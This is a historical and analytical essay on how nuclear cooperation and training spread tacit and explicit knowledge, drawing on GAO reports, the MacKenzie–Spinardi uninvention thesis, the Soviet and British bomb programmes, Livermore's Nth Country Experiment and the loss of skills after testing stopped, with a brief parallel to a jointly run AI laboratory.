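# Trained scientists and tacit knowledge as the lasting product of nuclear cooperation

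## What a nuclear cooperation programme passes on

Nuclear cooperation is help between countries with the civilian uses of atomic energy, such as research reactors, power stations, medical isotopes and basic physics. From the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both offered it on a large scale, including training for foreign scientists. Some of those scientists later worked on nuclear weapons in China, India and North Korea. When cooperation ends, a supplier can stop delivering fuel, and inspectors can keep visiting the reactors for as long as the host country lets them in, but nobody can take back what the scientists have learned. How much this matters depends on what kind of knowledge they gained and on whether a country with the right people still needs anything else from abroad. The same question applies to proposals for an AI laboratory run jointly by several states, because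 its researchers would also eventually go home.

### Atoms for Peace and Dubna

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace on 8 December 1953, under which the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory near Chicago, describes the proposal as an effort to restore the scientific cooperation that the war had ended. A new Atomic Energy Act loosened the legal restrictions in 1954, and Argonne's International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering began its first session on 14 March 1955, with 40 students from 20 countries. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979) that the schools at Argonne and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took qualified students from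 friendly countries, usually sponsored by their own governments, and taught only unclassified material. The attendance lists show nobody from the Soviet bloc. The government ended these courses in 1965 because universities had begun to teach the same subjects, not because of worries about weapons.

Eleven socialist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, on 26 March 1956: Albania, Bulgaria, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, North Korea, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. JINR's *History* gives its main task as peaceful research in nuclear and high-energy physics. The Soviet Union supplied the site and two particle accelerators, one still under construction. A Soviet physicist became director, with a Pole and a Czech as his deputies. Access seems to have depended on membership. Vietnam joined in the summer of 1956,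 and Albania and China withdrew in the 1960s. Foreigners at Dubna did research beside Soviet colleagues, whereas those at the Argonne school mainly took courses. Most of the research at Dubna had little to do with the industrial work of making weapons material.

### Materials, equipment, documents and people

A cooperation programme can hand over materials, equipment, documents and trained people. These differ greatly in what the supplier can do about them afterwards.

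Nuclear material is the easiest to control, because it can be weighed, and a supplier can withhold the next shipment and ask inspectors to check on the last one. Even so, the United States has had trouble keeping track of it. By the early 1980s it had exported more than 16,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons as well as research reactors, to 43 countries. GAO's *Obstacles to U.S. Ability to Control and Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* found the central tracking system inaccurate and unreliable. Between 1956 and 1962, 35 countries also received about $9 million in American grants towards research reactors. Equipment of this kind is harder to take back than material, but it is also hard to hide. A reactor stays where it was built, inspectors can visit it, and it cannot run without fuel.

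A government cannot recall a document once it has published it. From 1954 to 1968, the United States gave 62 countries and five international organisations a total of 87 libraries, each with about 60,000 unclassified documents. At an international conference in 1955, 1,428 delegates from 73 nations exchanged more than 1,000 papers, which contained much previously secret information. In 1984 and 1985, the Department of Energy produced 258 documents on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, and made them available to anyone who wanted them. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, countries that posed a proliferation or security risk obtained copies.

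A supplier's control over the people it trains comes almost entirely at the start, when it chooses whom to admit and what to teach. After that it may not know where they are. GAO found in 1979 that neither the Department of Energy, the State Department nor the national laboratories routinely kept track of what former trainees were doing. In 1977 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, limited fellowships in sensitive technologies to people whose home country accepted inspection of the facilities that would benefit. But this rule applied to facilities, so it would do little about a trained chemist who moved to a plant the inspectors didn't know about.

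American officials worried more about material than about training because nobody, however well trained, can build a nuclear weapon without enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The founders of the Argonne school had started from the opposite thought, that American nuclear material would do other countries little good unless they had people who knew how to handle it. Both points are right, but neither shows whether a country will find material or trained people harder to get. Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) counters the officials' reasoning directly by arguing that people with the right knowledge can make more material even if other countries cut off the supply completely. Whether they can depends on what their training covered and whether they have a plant to work in.

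### Making the material and making the device

A nuclear weapons programme produces fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) and designs and builds the device. Three technologies are central to producing the material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Reprocessing recovers the plutonium that forms in reactor fuel. Heavy water allows certain reactors to run on natural uranium, so they can produce plutonium without enrichment. All three technologies have civilian uses, and the usual methods of enriching uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons.

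GAO listed ten disciplines that bear on a weapons programme: physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science, and nuclear, chemical, metallurgical, mechanical, electrical and mining engineering. It described what each contributes to peaceful work and to weapons. For producing fissile material, the two sets of entries are nearly the same. An engineer who can design a civilian reprocessing plant knows most of what is needed to design a military one. The entries without a civilian counterpart mostly concern the weapon itself. So ordinary nuclear cooperation, even when everyone involved is honest about its purpose, prepares people better for producing fissile material than for designing a bomb.

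GAO thought that a nuclear education might be vital to a programme abroad that had to start from nothing, although few weapons staff at the American laboratories came from a nuclear speciality. It obtained the professional backgrounds of 1,153 people assigned to weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos. Only 75 came from nuclear engineering or another nuclear speciality, against 380 from general physics and 217 from mechanical engineering. The United States had been making weapons-grade material for decades, so designers at those laboratories could take the material for granted.

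GAO concluded that nobody could accurately estimate how much American training had contributed, because there was no way to know what the trainees or their governments intended, and the US government had neither the data nor the methods. Officials said that the courses covered only information already cleared for the public, that countries could go to other suppliers, and that the United States was more likely to restrain foreign programmes by taking part in them than by staying out. At least 23 other countries offered nuclear training. The officials' argument is a fair defence of American training in particular, but it has little bearing on training in general, because a student who learns the same skill in another country also takes it home.

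### Explicit and tacit knowledge

There is some reason to doubt the claim that courses did no harm because they covered only published information. The claim assumes that a person can learn in a library what a student learns in a laboratory. But the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which GAO consulted, said that although open publications contained fairly detailed descriptions of a fission device, building one remained very difficult and hazardous, even for people with advanced scientific and engineering skills.

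Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, as in a report, a drawing or a computer file, and so can store and copy without its author. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People learn it by doing the work or by working beside someone who knows how. Carrigan takes these definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed American weapons designers.

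The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that we can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. According to Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi was also motivated by a fear that states would take over the planning of science, and he wanted to show that they could never possess the personal knowledge on which research depends.

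The early history of the cyclotron shows how tacit knowledge travels. A cyclotron uses a large magnet to drive particles round in a widening spiral until they are moving very fast. Ernest Lawrence invented it at Berkeley, and his group published many papers about it, but other physicists still had trouble building one from them. When Merle Tuve, one of the leading experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked. Frédéric Joliot tried to build one on his own in Paris, got the magnet design wrong and had to ask Berkeley for help. Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School* gives an idea of what the papers left out. For years the staff sealed the vacuum chamber with wax, which kept cracking, and they named the recurrent leaks after the people who had found them.

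Almost every cyclotron laboratory in 1939 had a direct tie to Berkeley. Dennis writes that only people who had already built a cyclotron could build another one elsewhere. The ties alone do not prove that, since anyone planning an expensive machine would sensibly go to the people who had one running. Joliot's attempt is better evidence, but it is a single case, and he needed some help rather than a complete crew.

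### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi left unclear why people cannot put their tacit knowledge into words. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied the question since the early 1970s, separates three reasons in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* and calls the resulting kinds of knowledge relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe but has not described. The owner may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the other person needs it. Collins found it among British scientists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, in the 1970s. He visited six of the seven laboratories involved and found that nobody had got a laser working from written sources alone, without personal contact. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and some scientists made it short because they were copying a working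 laser, without knowing that the length mattered. Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can hardly count as knowledge of any kind, since nobody knew it. The objection seems philosophically right, but it changes little for anyone trying to control the spread of a technology, because people who had seen a working laser could reproduce the short lead whether or not this counts as knowledge.

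Iran's enrichment programme had a similar gap in tacit knowledge. Carrigan retells an account that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation gave on television. Many of the country's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, were destroying themselves, and the engineers could not see why. Technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and the traces of sweat were enough to unbalance them. An experienced colleague could have explained this in one sentence. The Iranians worked it out themselves, but lost a number of machines and probably some weeks.

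Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. Polanyi gave a formula for keeping balance, in which the radius of the turn that corrects a wobble should be proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. No rider can use the formula, but Collins points out that a robot with quick enough reactions might, so somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard method of copying DNA, is a laboratory example. According to Dennis, each laboratory at first had one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Over time manufacturers built much of that skill into a machine, and today a laboratory buys the machine and trains its staff to run it.

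Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person picks it up by living or working in that group. The rules of a language are the standard example. Collins thinks nobody can foresee a way of writing this kind down, though he says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that people can in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. The cyclotron is a rough laboratory parallel. Berkeley Lab reports that Japanese physicists who had been to Berkeley reproduced every detail they had seen there, including the stop-gaps and makeshift repairs. They had the whole design but lacked the group's sense of which parts mattered. Somebody at Berkeley could presumably have told them some of this, so part of the gap was relational. Collins expects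 this mixture, since in practice the three kinds mostly occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge require different amounts of contact. A conversation can pass on a relational detail, but a somatic skill takes practice. Collective knowledge requires membership of a working group, and it is easier to carry home if several people have been members. The Argonne school seems to have understood this, at least in practice. According to GAO, the school encouraged countries to send small groups whose members would specialise in different areas and could together take home an understanding of the whole nuclear field.

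PCR also shows that the need for experienced people can shrink as their skill is built into equipment that anyone can buy. The same happened with cyclotrons, and manufacturers now sell particle accelerators to industry. There is no such market for nuclear weapons, so a new programme has to get the skill from people who have it or work it out again. Dennis thinks that lacking this skill will probably make a programme fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it.

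## Tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design

The classic argument that weapons knowledge moves mainly with people is about bomb design, the part of the work for which civilian training prepares people least. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that a country could own every document from an earlier weapons programme and still have to reinvent part of the weapon. MacKenzie reprinted the article, with small changes, in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

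The argument has three steps. Designing a nuclear weapon takes judgement that documents do not hold. Designers acquire this judgement through practice and through years of working under people who already have it. So people who have only the documents must rebuild the judgement for themselves, and there is no reason in principle why this should be easier than it was the first time. (The two sociologists went on to conclude that nuclear weapons could in a sense be lost if everybody stopped designing them.)

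If this is right, copying a bomb should be slow even with good drawings, and the copy should differ slightly from the original because the copiers have to fill the gaps in their own way. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for evidence in the wartime history of Los Alamos, in interviews with weapons designers and in the record of later national programmes.

### What the first designers had to learn

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave its first recruits five lectures on what physicists already knew, which included the basic idea of the bomb. Some physicists thought little else remained to be done. Edward Teller recalled that his friend Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had warned him not to join, because once there was enough plutonium it would be easy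 to put a bomb together.

The early plans for the laboratory were correspondingly small. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, guessed that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the whole laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

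Part of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but many tasks that had looked simple also turned out to be hard. The physicists had expected to use a gun, which would fire one piece of fissile material into another, and assumed they could buy one from the army or navy. No suitable gun existed, so Los Alamos had to design it. In 1944 they found that plutonium made in reactors would not work in a gun. They turned to implosion, in which explosives compress the core from all sides, but few of them knew the relevant branch of physics well. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, much of their intuitive understanding of it came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in the motion of fluids.

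This history shows that nuclear physics was not enough to make a bomb, but it does not show that the missing knowledge was tacit. The trouble with plutonium, for example, came from a quantity that nobody had yet measured in reactor-made material, and anyone could write down the figure once it was measured. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists might have lacked only explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They think the historical record counts against this, but admit that historians had not examined it with that question in mind.

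### Interviews with weapons designers

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore in California, the second American weapons laboratory. They spoke to designers and to specialists in the computer programs designers use. The interviews were unclassified, so they learned about the design process, not the features of particular weapons.

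By then a typical design program ran to between 100,000 and a million lines of code, but designers still had to judge which results to trust. They said that even the best programs left out important physics, and one thought that the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. They considered a prediction good if the measured force of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. One designer had tried to put the knowledge behind these judgements into a classified textbook, but had given up because it was "too dynamic".

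A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Few people got that far. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty around 1976. Another estimated that there were roughly forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos in the late 1980s. Dennis writes that the country had only 50 such people even at the height of the Cold War, but this seems to be the late-1980s figure applied to the wrong period.

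Designers exercised some of this judgement as a group. Senior designers reviewed every design at length before it went into production, and younger designers brought their computer results to them to check. This seems to be what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Designers also had to use their judgement in manufacturing. A weapon has thousands of parts, and some get scratched in the factory. Throwing away or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much, so the factories asked the laboratories which scratches mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore answered 150 to 200 of these queries a month for each weapon system.

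The interviewees may have exaggerated how hard they would be to replace. Most were senior, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found many of them through one another. The laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests at the time, and it helped their case to say that designers needed experience of real explosions. Spinardi (1998) observes in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that disagreement over the content and importance of tacit knowledge parallels social interests. Still, the few laboratory members who favoured a test ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

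A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons. The American laboratories had spent decades making bombs smaller and lighter, and had pushed the designs close to the point where a small error causes a failure. One interviewee called much of the physics of nuclear weapons "quite forgiving", and this is especially true of larger, simpler designs, which a country would presumably build first. So the ten years it takes to train an American designer are a poor guide to how long a new programme would need.

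### Soviet and British attempts to copy the bomb

The record of the national programmes is more useful here because it concerns first weapons. The dates below are from MacKenzie and Spinardi, and the starting dates are approximate.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Worked with people from an earlier programme | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
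| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence that it did |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

Every later programme took longer than the first one, including the two that set out to copy it.

The Soviet Union had unusually good documents on the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, had worked on the core of the plutonium bomb, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a written description of the bomb with a detailed diagram. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and his colleagues had not worked on the Manhattan Project. Khariton already had his own design under way, but he and his colleagues decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

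When Khariton asked for 70 people for his new laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. By his account, the information from Fuchs did little to reduce the experimental work, because Soviet scientists still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The engineering gave them more trouble than the physics. They had little idea how to manufacture anything in quantity, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as Khariton's deputy to take charge of engineering. The bomb they tested in 1949 differed only slightly from the American original.

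This is roughly what one would expect if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right. However, the repeated experiments do not necessarily mean the documents were inadequate, because a team that got its design from a spy would have wanted to check it anyway before risking scarce plutonium.

Along with information, Britain had more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, several of them in central positions. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then ended the collaboration. The British had left their written records behind under their agreement with the Americans, so they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. Fuchs was especially helpful because he had been memorising other people's work for the Soviet Union and had also taken some papers with him.

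The manual helped the British less than they had hoped. They could list the components and explain the principle of the bomb, but no member of the mission had seen every part of the work. Their knowledge of how to handle plutonium metal was sketchy, and none of them knew how to make the vessels for melting it. Even in areas where they felt confident, such as the shaped explosive charges, they had trouble with manufacturing and were not sure until the summer of 1952 that the charges would be good enough. A plan from November 1944 had expected a staff of fewer than 400 for all British atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 people, excluding industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

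The British bomb also differed from the American one, which MacKenzie and Spinardi count as a failure to duplicate it. But the first design change, in 1950, came from a safety concern. The British wanted the crew to finish assembling the weapon in flight, so that no bomber would take off with a complete one, and then realised that a mistake during assembly could start a chain reaction. They would have had this reason to change the design even if they had known exactly how to copy it. Some of the delay also had ordinary causes. Other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff, and the team had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still at Los Alamos. Those results were explicit knowledge that would have fit on a few sheets of paper.

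### The time it takes to make fissile material

A simpler explanation for why copying took so long is that neither country had any plutonium when it began. The Soviet Union had to create an entire atomic industry before it could test a copy of the American bomb. In the United States, the workforce that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford reached 45,000, about fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the national record mixes the task of producing the material with that of designing the bomb. The record doesn't show how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start, so the table does not measure how hard it is to design a bomb.

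The cost of the material may also have made the design work look harder than it had to be. The plutonium for the first bombs cost about a billion dollars in 1940s prices, and nobody wanted to waste it. Explosive castings cost so little by comparison that Los Alamos used more than 20,000 in 18 months of trials and rejected many others as inferior. A programme that is waiting years for its plutonium has the time and motive to be this careful. The project's leaders did not want to risk using a smaller design staff, so the size of the staff does not show that a smaller one would have failed.

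### France and Livermore

The French scientists who took part in the wartime bomb project worked in its Anglo-Canadian branch, where their experience was in producing fissile material, not designing a bomb. France then had to design its weapon without help from anyone who had designed one, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign that France tried to copy an existing model. It opened two research centres in 1955, one for nuclear materials and one for explosives. By 1957 more than 750 people were working on the project, not counting those who produced plutonium, and the number tripled in the next two years. France's first test, in February 1960, succeeded.

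France took five years, the same as Britain, without any Los Alamos veterans. The comparison is imperfect because France started later, when more information was public, and the British test had already shown that a medium-sized country could do it. Still, if experience at Los Alamos had been decisive, one would expect a clearer gap between the two.

Livermore, founded in September 1952, is a useful case because it already had access to fissile material from the American stock. Its cleared staff could also read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had ever designed a nuclear weapon. The core staff were about forty people from Berkeley, half of them young physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and relations with Los Alamos were too strained for much collaboration in person.

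Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both failed. One left the tower that had held the bomb standing, and the staff tried to pull it down with a jeep, but their rivals photographed it first. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after its founding.

Dennis presents these failures as a sign of how hard it is to make a weapon without tacit knowledge. They are weaker evidence than they look, because Livermore had deliberately chosen a new kind of core, apparently to make bombs smaller, instead of following the design in the documents. The five countries in the table were more cautious with their first bombs, and all of those bombs worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this record counts against a strong version of their view. Livermore's failures do suggest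 that inexperienced people can't tell from good documents which changes to the design are safe. An experienced designer might have known, though the designers at Los Alamos had never built such a core either.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began a secret project that came close to testing the argument directly. American officials worried about what they called the Nth country problem, the spread of nuclear weapons to an unknown number of further countries. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could design a credible weapon from published sources alone. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has assembled the surviving documents, although the Department of Energy has removed most of the technical content.

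The experiment began with two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore chose the three for their ignorance of the subject. They had security clearances only because the law would treat anything they invented as secret. They could read open literature and use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no experienced designer could give them a hint by looking surprised.

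The physicists' task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosion that a small country could build in small numbers. Livermore had expected this to take a year, but it took nearly three, with the physicists working part-time for a total of about three person-years. They could have finished much earlier with a uranium gun, but they chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it had more potential for development and partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem.

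Dobson and Selden learned whether their design would have worked only after their final briefing. Dobson remembered James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, telling them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

The participants in the Nth Country Experiment had one great advantage over the wartime scientists. They knew that a bomb was possible, as *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) points out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Congress in 1945 that the explosion had revealed more to the world's scientists than anything else could. Every country has had this advantage since 1945, so it does not make the experiment less relevant.

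The experiment is a problem for the first step of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, at least for simple weapons. Three people with no apprenticeship and no documents from an earlier programme produced a design that experienced designers thought would work. They acquired whatever judgement they needed on their own in three years.

The obvious objection is that the experiment produced only a paper design. The experimenters assumed that their imaginary country already had explosives factories, workshops for the components and a bunker for test firings. In the report's cost estimate, plutonium production was the main expense, at about $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it with several hundred people. None of the three had to machine plutonium or cast explosives, the kind of practical work that gave the Soviet and British teams so much trouble. A real country would also have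 had nobody like Frank to confirm that the design was sound, though the experimenters thought it credible without a test.

Frank did not think the experiment made experience irrelevant. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about fission weapons, but understanding was much harder to transfer. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, he suggested they could not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

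The reply is correct, but it is also a large concession, because it bases the importance of tacit knowledge on making the weapon rather than designing it. MacKenzie and Spinardi always held that both require tacit knowledge, and their argument still holds for manufacturing. But their most striking evidence was the designers' long apprenticeships, which now seem to matter mainly for advanced weapons.

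### Three claims about tacit knowledge

People who cite these cases tend to conflate three claims: that a weapons programme needs tacit knowledge, that getting it from experienced people saves time, and that only people who have already built weapons can supply it.

The cases support the claim that a programme needs tacit knowledge, though they are not a severe test of it. Every programme whose history is known in detail struggled with practical problems that its documents had not solved. Iraq is a good example, because by the 1980s a country could buy much of the equipment that earlier programmes had to invent. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras, and collected the published literature thoroughly. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found at least five designs, each better than the last, but no final one. MacKenzie and Spinardi report a shortage of skilled staff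 in both weapons design and uranium enrichment. Here too the shortage of fissile material is part of the explanation, since an Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled the reactor that may have been meant to supply plutonium.

A programme that aimed only for a crude weapon might need much less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone with enough fissile material could make a crude bomb from readily available equipment and knowledge. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, according to which the work would probably go wrong without someone experienced in the particular techniques. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried it, so there is no direct evidence either way.

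Experienced people plausibly save a weapons programme time, but national comparisons offer little evidence of it. Britain had veterans of Los Alamos and took five years to build a bomb, a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only papers. Stalin gave his programme far greater resources, so the comparison does not show that the veterans were useless. They probably saved Britain some time, since they had at least seen the finished bomb and knew which problems had already been solved, but these cases do not show whether they saved a few months or several years.

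Published information also saved time. The Smyth Report, the official American history released in August 1945, disclosed that the Manhattan Project had produced both plutonium and uranium-235. Together with the material from Fuchs, it gave the Soviet team the confidence to concentrate on plutonium first instead of pursuing every approach at once. The Soviet Union, Britain and China also moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, which MacKenzie and Spinardi take as a sign that tacit knowledge matters less at that stage. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible must also have helped. The Nth Country physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, but a country can run tests without outside instruction.

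Weapons designers can develop the necessary tacit knowledge without learning it from earlier builders. The Americans had no earlier builders to learn from, and the Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without working beside any. Dennis himself says that the tacit knowledge in the Soviet and British programmes was mostly reinvented rather than transferred.

Much of this tacit knowledge came from neighbouring fields. Khariton had studied explosions during the war, and James Tuck, who first suggested the shaped charges used at Los Alamos, had worked on armour-piercing weapons in Britain. Dennis gives some of the credit to amateur radio, which taught a generation of American physicists to solder and to find faults in a circuit. Civilian nuclear power teaches skills that are closer still to weapons work, such as handling and machining fissile material. Reactor designers also calculate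 how neutrons behave in that material, using much the same mixture of theory, experiment and computer modelling as weapons designers. In South Africa, foreign cooperation on nuclear power raised the technical competence of the country's nuclear engineers, scientists and technicians, though it did not directly help the weapons programme.

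## Whether weapons knowledge can be lost

Weapons designers can develop tacit knowledge for themselves, but a country that stops designing weapons can lose it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design stops and no new generation learns from the existing designers, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense", and reviving them would partly mean reinventing them. If this argument is right, training scientists abroad has a lasting effect only where those scientists keep working and pass on what they know.

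### The uninvention thesis

The usual view is that nobody can undo the discovery of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree when it comes to explicit knowledge. By the 1990s, half a century of publications had made much of it public. As early as 1946, a high-school physics teacher had reportedly worked out the size of an atomic bomb from the Smyth Report. Knowledge stored in so many places will survive unless there is a social catastrophe.

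Tacit knowledge could disappear, because skills decay without practice and are lost when the last people who have them die. MacKenzie and Spinardi give two generations without any design or production as an example of a gap long enough for this to happen. They do not discuss whether such a gap is likely or desirable.

The loss of weapons knowledge need not be permanent. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skills of Stone Age toolmakers, which died out in industrial societies long ago. Nobody can be sure they work flint the same way, but that would hardly matter to someone who only wanted a sharp edge. Similarly, a government that wanted a bomb would probably care little whether its methods matched those of the original designers.

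It is less clear how hard a revival would be. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that reinventing nuclear weapons would be much harder than people commonly think. But they also thought the record of earlier programmes would help, because it shows how hard the task is. The builders would also have the usual advantages of a late starter, such as skills from civilian nuclear power and the knowledge that a bomb is possible. So a revival would very likely be easier overall than the Manhattan Project, even if some individual skills took just as long to relearn.

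### How long a trained group remains useful

A scientist who trains at 25 can work for about 40 years, so people who trained in the late 1950s could have staffed a programme into the 1990s without being replaced. A government that hopes a rival's skills will fade may therefore have to wait decades. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how, when the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States instead helped to set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian projects, partly to keep their expertise from reaching weapons programmes in other countries.

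However, forty years is an upper limit, because it assumes that people keep practising. Continuing work probably does the most to preserve expertise, since it both exercises existing skills and trains new people. *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002), an anthropological study of Los Alamos, describes how this worked during the Cold War. Somebody would propose a new design or ask how an existing weapon would behave under unusual conditions. A team of physicists, engineers, chemists, machinists and technicians then built an experimental device and exploded it under the Nevada desert. By the end of the Cold War, one round of this took between six months and five years. Several rounds were always under way at once, so newcomers could always learn on a project beside experienced staff.

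A school can supply recruits, as India's training school did, but the recruits still need a project to work on. The Los Alamos system depended on a steady demand for new weapons. The military generally expected to replace a weapon with a newer one after 15 to 20 years, and the average age of the stockpile never rose above 15 years. A country that built a few bombs and then stopped would have no such demand, so its designers would have few chances to train successors.

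Good records slow the loss, but organisations are bad at keeping them. Ritchie draws on Zahar Koretsky, who studies how technologies decline, to list ways organisations lose knowledge: written methods degrade, data go missing, experienced people retire or change careers, and their personal records disappear when they die. This can happen even in an organisation that fully intends to carry on with the technology.

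Related civilian work can preserve some of the skills after weapons work stops. Ritchie thinks a civilian nuclear power programme could sustain relevant expertise, materials and equipment, especially if the country also enriches uranium or reprocesses used fuel.

Civilian expertise can fade as well. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that 24 countries attended a conference in 2005 on preserving knowledge in the nuclear industry. Germany had decided to close all its nuclear power stations over about 15 years, and the number of students in nuclear science had already fallen sharply, presumably because they saw little future in the field. The authorities still needed experts to oversee the plants until the last one closed.

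### What happened after nuclear testing stopped

In June 1992, the US government cancelled all orders for new nuclear weapons. In September, Congress passed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests, which took effect on 1 October. Thirty years later, the country had not resumed testing. The laboratories kept their budgets, their computers and much of their staff, but designers could no longer learn their trade by developing and testing new weapons.

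Designers had also proved themselves through tests. A senior designer told McNamara that lawyers have the bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had only the experience of a nuclear test. Each year, experts from the laboratories and the government certify that the existing weapons will work. The designer called this a "paper exercise" and asked who would certify the experts, and later their replacements. His colleagues no longer thought of themselves as designers. Their job was now to assess defects in ageing weapons and decide which defects mattered.

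The Department of Energy, which ran the laboratories, warned in 1997 that knowledge and skills unique to nuclear weapons would atrophy. It had a reason to stress this danger because it needed money for the research programme that was replacing nuclear tests. McNamara's interviews show that designers were worried, but not how much skill, if any, they had lost. That would be hard to measure, because the obvious way to check a designer's judgement is a nuclear test of a weapon the designer has worked on.

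There is better evidence about the skill of running a nuclear test. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to stay ready to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a decision. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada site, held exercises and maintained a list of retired people with testing experience they could call back. These precautions addressed most of the obvious ways of losing a skill.

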